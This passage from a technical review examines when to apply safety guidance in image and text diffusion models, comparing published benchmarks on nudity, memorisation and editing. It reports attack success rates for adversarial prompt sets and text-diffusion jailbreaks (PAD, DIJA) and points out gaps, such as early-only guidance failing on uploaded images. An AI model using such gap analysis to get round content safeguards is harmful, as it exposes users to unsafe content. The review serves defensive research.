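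A wedge-shaped boundary with edges midway between the forbidden cluster and its neighbours would avoid the problem. One-eighth of the noise starts inside the wedge, and because the clusters are symmetrical, an ideal model never moves a point across the wedge's edges. Nobody knows whether a boundary with this property exists for nudity in a real image generator.

The text prompt is another reason for doubt, because it keeps steering the image after the safety guidance stops. Kim and colleagues observe that the model's own drift can dominate on the MMA-Diffusion prompts. With such a prompt, an image that was barely safe at the deadline could still become unsafe.

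They also conclude that switching the guidance off improves fidelity. The theorem doesn't support this, because h measures only safety, and the formulas contain no term for texture and no penalty for late guidance. The theorem would allow guidance to continue to the last step, so the case for stopping earlier has to rest on the damage that late corrections do to fine detail.

### Differences between the theorem and the program

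Kim and colleagues assume in their proofs that the push from the reference images aligns with the ideal barrier direction near the boundary. They list this assumption as a limitation and plan to relax it by measuring the mismatch between the two directions.

The assumption is strong because the push has to improve safety by at least μ everywhere in the band. If the push leads to a nude in a pose missing from the reference set, the image moves further from the references without becoming safer.

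The theorem also describes a simpler sampler than the one in the nudity tests. It assumes deterministic motion, but those tests used the random DDPM sampler. In the theorem, the push is applied directly to the noisy image, whereas the program corrects the estimate of the clean image.

The last difference changes what counts as a fixed budget. On the simplest schedule, a correction of constant size moves the noisy image more in later steps, in proportion to 1/t. With L = 2, this growth cancels the early advantage by t = 0.2, so a correction of a given size would have as much effect then as at the start, even for an image on the unsafe side.

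### Timing in text diffusion models

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues warn that their theory may not apply to text. It assumes that the drift weakens towards the end, which they consider typical of image and video generators. (This is not true of all of them, since in a flow-matching model on the simplest schedule, each training example moves from noise to image at constant speed.) To save time, some text diffusion models fill in only a few words in the early steps and many more later, so their updates can grow. Kim and colleagues write that such models violate the theorem's assumptions and would need a separate analysis.

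The Safety-Aware Denoiser for text nevertheless applies guidance early in sampling. Yusuf and colleagues cite the image papers as evidence that guidance should be strong at first and fade later. In their main test, with guidance in the first quarter of the steps, the share of unsafe continuations of toxic prompts fell from 38.4 to 32.6 percent for MDLM and from 19.8 to 14.8 percent for the larger LLaDA.

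Both are masked models, which generate text by filling in blanks. The standard sampler keeps each word it fills in, so a correction can change only the remaining blanks. Early guidance therefore matters for a reason unrelated to barrier functions. If the model fills in the same number of words at each step, guidance in the first quarter of the steps directly shapes only a quarter of the words, but those words become the context for the rest.

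Yusuf and colleagues also tested other windows. Longer ones reduced quality without making the text safer, and windows placed after the first quarter had little effect on either. They chose their windows by trial and error, and note that a limit on the method's approximation error, which they have not derived, would allow a more principled choice.

Guiding fewer steps also saves time in text generation, though the saving for images is negligible. LLaDA produced 0.382 texts per second without guidance, 0.313 with 64 guided steps and 0.241 with 192.

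Yusuf and colleagues applied guidance during roughly the first 18 of 64 steps and tested it against two attacks designed for text diffusion models. On LLaDA-1.5, it reduced the success rate of the PAD attack from 43.6 to 29.0 percent, but that of the DIJA attack only from 64.3 to 62.8 percent. They conclude that the method is most effective against attacks that depend on the model committing to a harmful answer early.

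Preventing memorisation required later guidance. The team gave MDLM the first 90 percent of passages from its training data and measured how closely its continuations matched the originals. Without guidance, the overlap was 18.59 percent. The table shows the overlap for guidance with 1,000 reference passages at two strengths. Sampling runs from 1000 down to 0.

| Window | Overlap at η = 64 | Overlap at η = 128 |
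|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 500 | 17.32% | 16.92% |
| 750 to 500 | 17.33% | 17.03% |
| 1000 to 250 | 16.47% | 16.11% |
| 750 to 250 | 16.52% | 16.11% |

The windows from 1000 to 500 and from 750 to 250 are equally long, but the later one reduced copying more at both strengths. Leaving out the first quarter of the steps made almost no difference. Their quality scores were nearly the same, at 0.512 and 0.511 with the stronger guidance. The differences are small and have no error bars, and at the weakest settings the windows performed about equally. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that earlier is better. A likely reason is that copying depends on exact wording, which the model is still determining late in sampling, whereas a harmful theme can be established in the first few words.

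In *The Tokens Strike Back*, a follow-up from October 2026, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues changed where the correction acts as well as when. Their method, SADDER, uses the model's internal activations to correct only the word positions that resemble harmful text more than safe text. For the masked model LLaDA, which generated 32 tokens (words or parts of words) in 32 steps, they selected settings that stopped the correction after 8 or 16 steps.

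On toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, correcting every blank position for 8 steps lowered the unsafe rate from 38.6 to 32.4 percent. Correcting only the selected positions for 16 steps lowered it to 29.4 percent. The selective version also damaged harmless text much less. It raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, from 17.5 to 18.4, while the full correction raised it to 30.0. The two versions also differed in strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing, but it shows that a longer window doesn't have to do more harm if the correction is selective.

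The follow-up also tested uniform-state models, which can replace any word at any step. In this respect they are closer to image generators, where every part of the picture can change until the end. Yusuf and colleagues point out that guidance in a masked model must act on a position before the model fills it in, but that uniform-state models don't have this constraint. They therefore guided these models in all 128 steps.

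For one of them, UDLM, selective guidance lowered the unsafe rate from 68.5 to 45.9 percent. On harmless prompts, similarity to human-written continuations was 80.92 with selective guidance and 80.81 without guidance. Correcting every position gave an unsafe rate of 47.4 percent at best and a similarity of 80.49. Guidance up to the last step therefore did little harm by this measure, though the similarity score compares meaning and could miss clumsy wording. Selective guidance was compared with other safety methods but not with a shorter window, so it is unknown whether stopping early would have worked as well.

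## What experiments show about image quality

The control-theory argument has no term for image quality, so the case for stopping early depends on experiments that compare short and long guidance windows. Most of these experiments are in *Safety-Guided Flow*, where Kim and colleagues tested a ring of points, photographs of ImageNet subjects and imitations of a famous painting. Longer windows generally gave worse results. However, none of the tests measured fine detail, and in the largest one, extra noise rather than the push away from the reference images may have caused the loss of quality.

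### Points on a ring

Kim and colleagues ran a test with eight clusters in a ring, using 2,048 reference points from the one forbidden cluster. Stopping the safety guidance halfway through sampling lowered the squared Wasserstein distance to the target, the seven permitted clusters, from 1.009 to 0.937.

A rough calculation that treats the ring as a straight line gives a score of about 1.5 for an accurate model with no guidance. It gives about 0.7 for a model that sends every forbidden point to one of the two neighbouring clusters without distorting either. This second score is above zero because the target has equal numbers of points in all seven clusters. Much of the remaining distance may therefore come from uneven numbers of points across clusters instead of misplaced points.

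The 0.07 gap between the two windows could also be due to chance. Unless both runs started from the same noise, random variation in the cluster sizes would shift the score by about 0.1 with 2,000 generated points per run. Kim and colleagues report only one value for each window, so the misplaced points in their plots are better evidence against full guidance.

### Photographs from Stable Diffusion 3

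The largest test was about variety rather than safety. Kim and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 3 for a photo of each of 500 ImageNet classes and pushed the results away from 50 training photographs of the same class, so every prompt asked for what those photographs showed. With a safety filter, this would normally happen only for unsafe prompts, so the test provides little evidence of how much the filter would degrade harmless images.

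The experiments tested SGF and the authors' own reimplementation of SPELL, each with guidance in all 50 steps (the full window) and with guidance only from t = 1.0 to 0.78 (the early window). Each table cell gives the results without reference images, with the early window, and with the full window. Prompt guidance is the strength of ordinary classifier-free guidance.

| Prompt guidance | Method and strength | FID (none / early / full) | Precision (none / early / full) | Aesthetic score (none / early / full) |
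|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | SGF, 1.0 | 29.77 / 31.81 / 36.81 | 0.883 / 0.836 / 0.811 | 5.554 / 5.560 / 5.727 |
| 3.5 | SGF, 0.03 | 29.77 / 31.95 / 37.26 | 0.883 / 0.833 / 0.808 | 5.554 / 5.564 / 5.733 |
| 3.5 | SPELL, 1.0 | 29.77 / 48.50 / 51.76 | 0.883 / 0.521 / 0.530 | 5.554 / 5.051 / 5.190 |
| 3.5 | SPELL, 0.03 | 29.77 / 32.77 / 38.23 | 0.883 / 0.826 / 0.794 | 5.554 / 5.576 / 5.733 |
| 5.5 | SGF, 1.0 | 34.58 / 35.87 / 39.91 | 0.855 / 0.841 / 0.816 | 5.651 / 5.656 / 5.774 |
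| 5.5 | SGF, 0.03 | 34.58 / 36.00 / 40.31 | 0.855 / 0.840 / 0.808 | 5.651 / 5.660 / 5.774 |
| 5.5 | SPELL, 1.0 | 34.58 / 34.58 / 40.20 | 0.855 / 0.793 / 0.767 | 5.651 / 5.596 / 5.709 |
| 5.5 | SPELL, 0.03 | 34.58 / 36.27 / 40.81 | 0.855 / 0.836 / 0.804 | 5.651 / 5.660 / 5.771 |

Early stopping gave a lower FID in all eight comparisons, by 3.3 to 5.6 points. For SGF at strength 1.0 and prompt guidance 3.5, early stopping avoided about 70 percent of the FID increase that full guidance caused. Precision was also higher with early stopping in all but one comparison.

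Kim and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, but the FID differences are probably too large to be due to chance. A different team, Kim and Kim (2026), repeated a test on the generator SDXL with ten random seeds in *Correcting Guided Diffusion Trajectories with Spectral Alignment*. FID had a standard deviation of about 0.5 with only 1,000 images per seed.

The aesthetic score, by contrast, was higher with full guidance in all eight comparisons, and full guidance with SGF also scored higher than the unguided model. We would expect this score to fall if late guidance visibly ruined hair and skin, but it mainly reflects overall appeal, so it could rise while small details get worse.

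The results on diversity are also mixed. Kim and colleagues write that early stopping enhances diversity, particularly as measured by the Vendi score. At prompt guidance 3.5, SGF with the early window raised that score slightly, from 2.88 to 3.08. But full guidance had a higher Vendi score than early stopping in seven of the eight comparisons, and at prompt guidance 5.5, SGF with the early window scored just below the unguided model.

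### Did the push cause the damage?

The strength of SGF's push made almost no difference to FID. At prompt guidance 3.5, full guidance gave an FID of 36.81 at strength 1.0 and 37.26 at strength 0.03. If the push caused the damage, a push 33 times weaker should have done much less. Weakening SPELL did lower its FID, but it levelled off at 38.23, close to SGF's value and well above the 29.77 measured without guidance. Something other than the strength of the push therefore seems to have added about seven points to FID.

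Choi and Yoon describe a possible cause. They found that SGF's official code adds fresh noise after each correction, whereas the usual sampler for Stable Diffusion 3 is deterministic. The steps that remain after a short window can remove this noise, but with a full window the code keeps adding it until sampling ends.

Choi and Yoon compared versions of SGF with different amounts of fresh noise on the eight-step version of FLUX.1. FID was 63.21 with the most noise, 62.22 with less and 61.69 with none, against 62.31 for the unguided model. The differences are small for a test with 1,000 images, but FID fell as the noise was reduced, as expected.

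The code in Kim and colleagues' appendix also implies a very small push. With SGF's adaptive kernel width, if all 50 references are at about the same distance r, the push at strength 1.0 is at most 15/r long. A 512-pixel image in Stable Diffusion 3 has a latent of 65,536 values. If these typically differ by about 1 between images, r is 256, and the push covers only 0.02 percent of the distance to the references. The share is even smaller for larger images. Unless another part of the program rescales the latents, such a small push could hardly change FID by several points.

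The test shows that running the whole SGF procedure to the end harms FID, but not that the reference images cause the harm. Someone could check this by repeating the full-window run with the strength set to zero and the fresh noise left on. If FID stayed near 37, the noise would be the cause.

### Munch's *The Scream*

The painting test gives more visible evidence. Kim and colleagues used a prompt asking for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings. The prompt mentions neither Munch nor *The Scream*, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates a scene that closely matches the painting's composition and style. The researchers used four versions of the painting as the reference set.

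Guidance from t = 1.0 to 0.8 removed Munch's style and left the portraits sharp and the background texture intact. When Kim and colleagues extended the window to 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, the geometry and background became more distorted with each extension.

The evidence consists of example pictures from one prompt. Longer windows also apply more guidance in total, so the test cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. The pictures suggest that longer windows can visibly damage an image, but they mostly affect shapes and backgrounds rather than fine detail.

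Four versions of the same painting are also an unusual reference set. Averaging four unrelated images with equal weight leaves a quarter of the fine-detail power of one image, while averaging 515 leaves 0.2 percent. These four share a composition, so their average keeps the figure, the bridge and the bands of sky. Subtracting it could distort the shapes and layout of a new image far more than subtracting an average of hundreds of different nudes.

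Kim and colleagues also show nudity prompts for which longer guidance windows reduced fidelity. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so we can't infer from these images how often the problem occurs. In a separate memorisation test, FID rose steadily as the window grew longer.

### Removing Chihuahuas

The Safe Denoiser paper includes two tests that continue guidance well beyond the early window. Neither compares this with a short window, but both show what longer guidance can do.

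In the first experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to stop an ImageNet model from producing Chihuahuas. They used Chihuahua photographs from the ImageNet validation set as references and applied the correction from index 800 to 200. They generated 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes, including the many unrelated to dogs.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on Chihuahuas | Accuracy on the other 999 classes |
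|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Sparse repellency | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Safe Denoiser | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The accuracy columns give the share of images that a classifier assigned to the requested class. The correction eliminated Chihuahuas, but it also reduced accuracy on the other classes from about three in four images to about one in seven (0.14). Kim and colleagues write that their method "excels" at generating the other 999 classes, but it did so only in comparison with sparse repellency. They report the 0.14 figure in an appendix, not in the main results.

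Some of the damage probably comes from correcting images that didn't need it. The similarity threshold applies only to text-to-image models, so in this test the guidance could push even a picture of a lorry away from Chihuahuas at every step where it was applied.

The loss mainly affects the subject of the image rather than its texture. The window covers the noise levels at which the model determines the image's class, so the correction may have done most of its harm well before the last steps. A run in which the correction stopped earlier would show how much of the harm came from the later steps.

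Precision fell only from 0.72 to 0.62, while accuracy fell sharply. These values seem to be the usual measure of precision, which counts a plausible photograph of the wrong object as a success. One appendix defines precision as the share of images that match their label, but the table cannot be using that definition, since only 14 percent of images matched in almost all of the classes.

### Shifting the balance of faces

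In the second test, Kim and colleagues took a face generator that produced more women than men and steered it away from 1,000 photographs of women. They applied guidance at every step, and FID improved.

| Method | Women | Men | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.0% | 36.0% | 109.07 |
| Sparse repellency | 53.1% | 46.9% | 130.52 |
| Safe Denoiser | 55.6% | 44.4% | 96.57 |

This result shows that guidance through the last sampling step does not always worsen FID. It does not show that individual faces improved. The comparison set contained only photographs of men, so generating more men would lower FID even if every face were exactly as sharp as before.

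This effect could explain the entire FID improvement of 12.5 points if differences due to sex made up about half of the original FID of 109. FID includes the squared difference between the average features of the two sets of images. If only the share of women changes, the part of this squared difference that comes from sex falls to (0.556/0.640)², or about 75%, of its original value.

Sparse repellency reduced the share of women further but raised FID by 21 points. Kim and colleagues report that it often produced faces with artefacts. Since FID can evidently detect severe damage in this setting, the Safe Denoiser probably did not damage images as badly, but it is still unknown whether it left skin and hair intact.

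### Why these scores can miss fine detail

FID uses a network that takes images 299 pixels wide, so larger images have to be shrunk first. An image 1,024 pixels wide can hold patterns of up to 512 cycles across, but only about 149 after shrinking. The CLIP and aesthetic scores use networks that take images 224 pixels wide, which leaves at most 112 cycles. The 128-cycle pattern from the earlier examples would barely remain for FID and would disappear for the other two, so damage to individual strands of hair could easily go unnoticed.

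FID combines quality with variety. In the ImageNet test at prompt guidance 5.5, SPELL at strength 1.0 with early stopping had the same FID as the unguided model, 34.58. Precision, which measures fidelity, fell from 0.855 to 0.793, while recall, which measures variety, rose from 0.082 to 0.125, so the gain in variety apparently offset the loss of fidelity in the FID score.

FID can stay almost the same even when individual images change a lot. Choi and Yoon generated pictures from 100 harmless prompts with and without SGF and measured LPIPS, a score of how different two images look to a neural network. SGF had an LPIPS of 0.341, the second highest of the seven methods tested, while their own method, VESFlow, had 0.002. On a separate set of 1,000 prompts, SGF changed FID only from 62.31 to 62.22. The pictures made with SGF were noticeably different but, as a group, about as realistic as those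 made without it.

Applying the Safe Denoiser only in an early window of sampling slightly improved FID on everyday scenes, but Kim and colleagues caution that such small gains may not be visible.

They also state that they did not report error bars, mainly because they lacked the computing resources. However, one small test, on the 475 longest I2P prompts, does include the spread between images. The mean aesthetic score was 6.03 with SAFREE and 5.94 after adding the Safe Denoiser, with a standard deviation of about 0.53 in each case. Early guidance thus had little effect on overall appeal, but the test did not compare it with guidance applied over more of the sampling steps.

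Together, the experiments support stopping safety guidance early as a practical rule for these programs. The evidence that this preserves fine detail in particular is mostly example pictures.

### Measuring the error at each frequency

No published study appears to have measured how the Safe Denoiser or SGF affects detail at each spatial frequency. Kim and Kim come closest, but they studied ordinary prompt guidance. They ran SDXL on 1,000 captions and compared the power at each frequency and sampling step with that of real images containing the same amount of noise. Moderate guidance brought the power closer to that of real images, but very strong guidance moved it further away.

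Kim and Kim then built a correction that moves the power at each frequency towards its expected value. It worked best when stopped at an intermediate step. Applying it until the end could leave artefacts, while applying it only in the early steps weakened its benefit. They add that the benefits of reducing the correction were often clearer in the images than in the scores. The correction uses no reference images, so edges from other images cannot explain the artefacts. Late intervention seems able to damage an image even when it is meant to improve it.

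Late guidance is not always harmful, however. *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* (2026) compared ordinary prompt guidance with guidance that contrasts a model with a weaker one. Prompt guidance corrected errors best at high noise levels, while the contrast with a weaker model worked better at low noise levels, late in sampling. The effect of a late correction depends on whether it suits the image already formed.

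Two other papers offer methods for a direct test. *CSFlow* (2026) compares the average power of generated and real images in each frequency band, using a logarithmic scale so that the strong low frequencies do not dominate. Its training method reduced the error by 33 to 51 percent in the middle bands but by only 6 percent at the highest frequency, and a single overall score would hide this difference. *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples* (2026) compares sets of 2,048 images made with the same labels and starting noise, which removes much of the random variation between methods.

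Applying such a test to safety guidance could also help identify the cause of the damage. In the earlier example with a practical weight of 0.24, oversharpening raises the power of all fine detail by 54 percent. Leftover noise adds the same amount of power to every band, so its relative effect grows toward the highest frequencies, where natural images have the least power.

Ghosts of the reference images would be much harder to find with power spectra. A ghost at 9 percent contrast adds less than 1 percent to the power of the fine detail, even if its edges are visible. Kim and Kim acknowledge that power spectra ignore phase, which determines where edges fall. A test for ghosts would therefore subtract each unsteered image from its steered counterpart and check whether the difference correlates negatively with the nearest reference images in each frequency band. For fine detail in unrelated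 pictures, the correlation should be close to zero. A consistently negative correlation that appeared only with late guidance would be direct evidence of the structural noise that Kim and colleagues describe.

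## What early-only steering does to safety coverage

In the nudity tests of *Safety-Guided Flow*, stopping image-based correction early let less unsafe content through, even though most of the run then had no such correction. In a test of copied photographs, stopping early slightly reduced protection and improved image quality. Early-only correction would probably fail when a user edits an unsafe picture, because the uploaded picture influences the output through most of the run.

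### Nudity benchmarks

The Safe Denoiser and SGF papers use the same test. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates images in 50 steps from three sets of adversarial prompts: 79 from Ring-A-Bell, 116 from UnlearnDiff and 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion. Both corrections use the 515 nude reference images and act only in the early steps, down to t = 0.78 for the Safe Denoiser and 0.6 for SGF. Kim and colleagues compared both corrections with the text-based methods SAFREE and SLD, and with ESD and RECE, which retrain the model to remove a concept. The table gives attack success rates on the adversarial prompts and quality scores on harmless COCO captions.

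| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| ESD | 45.6% | 42.2% | 62.8% | 27.38 | 30.59 |
| RECE | 17.7% | 28.4% | 65.1% | 33.94 | 30.29 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.59 | 29.10 |
| SLD + SGF | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.83 | 28.13 |
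| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.55 | 30.66 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.73 | 30.36 |

Both corrections made both text-based methods safer on every prompt set. On Ring-A-Bell, SAFREE's rates correspond to 22 nude images when it is used alone, 10 with the Safe Denoiser and 4 with SGF. The two corrections differ by only six images there and five on UnlearnDiff, so the difference could be due to chance. On the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, the improvement over SAFREE alone is far too large to be due to chance.

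The loss in quality on harmless prompts was small. With SAFREE, FID improved slightly and the CLIP score fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points. SLD with SGF had the lowest rate on MMA-Diffusion. Its FID was poor, but SLD alone had almost the same FID.

These results show that a correction confined to the early steps can add protection, but not whether a longer window would have added more. SGF used a longer window than the Safe Denoiser and had lower rates, but it also used a different strength and kernel width.

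Kim and colleagues also tested the Safe Denoiser on Stable Diffusion 3. On Ring-A-Bell, the attack success rate was 30.4 percent without protection, 27.8 percent with SAFREE and 20.3 percent with the Safe Denoiser. In a separate test, the rate fell as they added reference images, so some failures probably come from gaps in the reference set rather than the early cutoff.

The test for a wider range of harms used 10,000 prompts from CoPro, which covers seven categories. The scores below are inappropriate probabilities from the Q16 classifier, and lower is safer.

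| Category | SAFREE | SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | SLD | SLD + Safe Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.182 | 0.156 | 0.223 | 0.168 |
| Hate | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| Illegal activity | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.152 |
| Self-harm | 0.183 | 0.153 | 0.247 | 0.169 |
| Sexual | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Shocking | 0.150 | 0.159 | 0.158 | 0.165 |
| Violence | 0.206 | 0.185 | 0.217 | 0.212 |
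| Average | 0.153 | 0.144 | 0.170 | 0.151 |

The averages improved, but shocking content became more likely with both text-based methods, and so did illegal activity with SAFREE and hate with SLD. The increases are small and have no error bars. One possible cause is the random reference set, which probably includes harmless pictures because nobody screened it for unsafe content. Kim and colleagues tried only the early window here, so we don't know whether guiding later steps would have helped in the weaker categories.

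### Longer windows let more nudity through

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of timing on SAFREE with SGF. They compared five windows in each of three ways:

- **Equal strength:** every window started at t = 1.0 and used λ = 0.03 at each step, so longer windows applied more correction in total.
- **Equal budget:** every window started at 1.0, but longer windows used a weaker correction. The window from 1.0 to 0.4 is three times as long as the one from 1.0 to 0.8, so its strength was 0.01 instead of 0.03.
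- **Shifted window:** the length and strength stayed the same, and the window moved to later steps.

The window from 1.0 to 0.8 or the one from 1.0 to 0.6 had the lowest attack success rate in all three comparisons and on all three prompt sets. The rate rose as the window grew longer or moved later. A short window was better for both safety and image quality, so there was no tradeoff between them in this range.

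The equal-strength result is the most surprising. A longer window applies the same early corrections as a short one, then adds more. If the later corrections had no effect, the nudity rate would have stayed level. Unless the increase was due to chance, they brought nudity back in some images.

The equal-budget result is easier to explain, because spreading the correction over more steps weakens it while the subject of the image is still undetermined. Starting the window later has a similar effect, since a nude figure may already be fixed as the subject when the first correction is applied. The late windows prevented less nudity even though a correction of fixed size moves the noisy image more in later steps.

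Kim and colleagues think that prolonged guidance makes sampling unstable and leaves some images in unsafe regions. They compare this to the stray points in their ring simulation. They also show two series of images in which nudity reappears as the window grows, and two others in which they describe a loss of fidelity instead.

They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits how SGF works. Its kernel widens when the references are far away, so SGF keeps pushing an image that is already safe. This could move a clothed figure away from the reference nudes and towards a kind of nudity they don't cover. The prompt also still guides the network, so when the network repairs a disturbed part of the figure, it may fill that part with what the prompt describes.

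Kim and colleagues repeated the comparisons with the Safe Denoiser and found the same pattern, except on Ring-A-Bell, where the equal-strength window from 1.0 to 0.05 did not follow the trend. They give no reason. The exception could be due to chance, since with 79 prompts a single image changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. Or the long correction may have damaged some images so badly that NudeNet no longer recognised a nude body, which would lower the rate without producing usable pictures.

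The shortest tested window starting at 1.0 still covered the first fifth of the run. With no window, the rates would return to those of SAFREE alone, so some shorter window must offer too little protection. These tests do not show how short that window would be.

### Copied photographs

Longer guidance helped with a different task, preventing a model from copying its training images. Kim and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, until it often produced near-duplicates of the training photographs. They then prompted it with class names and used the training photographs of each class as references for SGF, with λ = 0.03 throughout.

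The reported metric is the 95th percentile of similarity between the generated images and the training photographs, the level that only the most similar 5 percent of generated images exceed. A lower value means less copying.

| Window | Similarity, 95th percentile | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.437 | 41.19 | 31.78 |
| 1.0 to 0.05 | 0.317 | 43.07 | 31.35 |
| 1.0 to 0.2 | 0.324 | 40.35 | 31.32 |
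| 1.0 to 0.4 | 0.334 | 36.97 | 31.15 |
| 1.0 to 0.6 | 0.328 | 35.66 | 30.93 |
| 1.0 to 0.8 | 0.338 | 32.44 | 30.93 |

Switching from the longest window to the shortest improved FID by 10.6 points but raised similarity from 0.317 to 0.338. The shortest window still achieved 83 percent of the longest window's reduction in similarity. This would be a good trade-off for many uses.

The trend is not perfectly steady, as the window ending at 0.6 had a lower similarity than the one ending at 0.4. The scores have no error bars, so differences between neighbouring windows may mean little. The CLIP score moved in the opposite direction from FID, falling slightly as the window became shorter.

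In the main results, Kim and colleagues report a similarity of 0.328 for early stopping, not 0.338. They define early stopping in this test as the window from 1.0 to 0.8, and the FID they report with it, 32.44, is for that window. But 0.328 matches the window from 1.0 to 0.6, so they may have copied it from the wrong row. Both values are higher than the 0.317 for the longest window.

Later guidance probably helps prevent copying because a near-duplicate matches a photograph in its details as well as its layout. An early correction can change the layout, but the model may still reproduce a memorised face or background later. The references used to prevent copying also include the photographs that the model might copy, so a late correction can subtract some of the right details. The nude references are less suited to this because they show other people in other rooms. Yusuf and colleagues saw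 a similar effect in text, where leaving out the first quarter of the steps hardly weakened protection against copied passages.

The 95th percentile is a limited measure of privacy because it does not count exact copies, and a single recognisable photograph of a real person can do harm. Someone who has to prevent such copies might reasonably accept a worse FID to apply guidance for more steps.

### When a prompt's content enters the image

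Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, studied when unsafe content enters images made by FLUX.1. This model divides the image into patches. At each layer, attention scores determine how much information each patch takes from other patches and from the words of the prompt. The team averaged these scores over ten prompts and tracked them across the sampling steps.

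In the first three steps, the prompt dominated. After that, the image patches exchanged information mainly with one another, and the prompt had little influence. The team normally uses 28 steps, so the first three are 11 percent of the run, about half the share that the Safe Denoiser corrects. By this measure, guidance applied only in early steps covers the steps when an unsafe prompt matters most.

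Attention scores show where information flows, but not the effect of intervening at a particular step. Yang and colleagues also tested an intervention, the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR). It stores the internal features of unsafe regions from a few example images and looks for similar patches in the new image. In the early steps, it replaces almost all the information in those patches with noise, and the later steps fill them in again. They compared this version with one that adds noise at every step. The table shows the share of images that still contained the unwanted content.

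| Content | No protection | Noise in early steps | Noise in all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 43.2% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Blood | 68% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Weapons | 72% | 40% | 35.5% |

On 1,039 adversarial nudity prompts, steering only in the early steps left 97 unsafe images, while steering to the end left about 8. Yang and colleagues' account of attention suggests a reason. Once unsafe content has entered some patches, the exchange between patches amplifies it. Later steps can therefore strengthen whatever early steering missed, and steering that is still active can correct it.

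This seems to contradict the SGF tests, possibly because the two methods intervene differently. SGF pushes the whole image away from stored pictures, including parts that are already safe. UVR acts only on patches that resemble unsafe content, so it is less likely to disturb a safe figure. Whether a late correction helps or does harm may depend on this selectivity.

The version with noise in all steps may still lose fine detail. Its CLIP score was almost unchanged for nudity, at 31.30 instead of 31.32, but a smeared patch of fabric could easily have little effect on this score. For weapons, the score fell from 30.92 to 30.02. Adding noise until the end also leaves the model no steps to repair smeared patches, and a detector might classify an image of a distorted body as safe. Yang and colleagues write that choosing the steps adaptively helps avoid artefacts from excessive suppression.

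### Editing an unsafe picture

The measurements look quite different for FLUX.1 Kontext, a version of the model that edits an uploaded picture according to written instructions. The model is meant to preserve most of this picture, which is separate from the unsafe reference set. Yang and colleagues found that the uploaded picture had the most influence during most of the sampling steps, and that the written instruction had less. The patches of the new image relied mainly on one another only in the last few steps.

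The model can therefore keep copying unsafe content from an input picture long after early guidance ends. For example, someone might upload a nude photograph and ask the model to add a necklace. Guidance in the first 11 of 50 steps might start to form a clothed figure, but the model would probably copy much of the nude body back from the photograph in the remaining 39 steps, because the edit is supposed to leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

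Safeguards that work on text also do poorly in image editing. One test started with 449 unsafe pictures generated from adversarial prompts. Without protection, 402 were still unsafe after editing. EraseAnything, which removes concepts from FLUX.1 through additional training, left 400 unsafe, and UVR left 151. For editing, UVR weakens the flow of information into unsafe patches, and the formula for this has no cutoff after the early steps.

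Yang and colleagues conclude that protection for editing should continue across the steps instead of stopping after an early window. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not test an early-only version of UVR on editing, and the attention scores come from only ten prompts. The Safe Denoiser and SGF papers do not test editing. Still, the attention scores are a good reason not to assume that a window chosen for text prompts will work on uploaded pictures.

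Running the Safe Denoiser to the end would be a poor remedy because its late correction changes the whole image and could damage details the user wants to keep. An editing method needs either to find the unsafe region and leave the rest alone, or to check the uploaded picture before sampling begins.

### A different meaning of "later timesteps"

A paper on another safety method, SafeDIG, seems to contradict the case for early steering. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that "applying the intervention at later diffusion timesteps yields stronger safety effects". SafeDIG steers a model's internal activity away from harmful content using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks that activity into separate features.

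The paper does not define "later timesteps", but it probably means runs with more sampling steps. The term can't refer to when steering acts, because the paper says images often become safer at later timesteps even without steering. The paper also describes the safest setting as a steering strength of 0.6 with "50 steps". The term could instead refer to how many steps had been completed when the image was examined. On either reading, the paper did not compare steering early in a run with steering late in the same run.

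The observation also comes from a small case study, apparently of one prompt for an old photograph of a zombie apocalypse. Xue and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not trace the safety effect to particular timesteps.

Their main experiments show more about where in the network to steer than about when. On FLUX.1, SafeDIG reduced the share of unsafe images from 24.7 to 11.5 percent. Steering was most reliable in the middle layers of the network and less stable in the last ones. All of these layers run in every sampling step, so later layers do not correspond to later steps. The steering formula has no time window, and the team did not compare it with a version that stops early.

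### Lettering and other small content

Most of these tests concern content that fills much of the picture. A slur on a small sign, an extremist symbol on a badge or an offensive gesture in the background might take shape after early guidance has ended. None of the experiments above tests lettering, so this risk is an inference from how images form.

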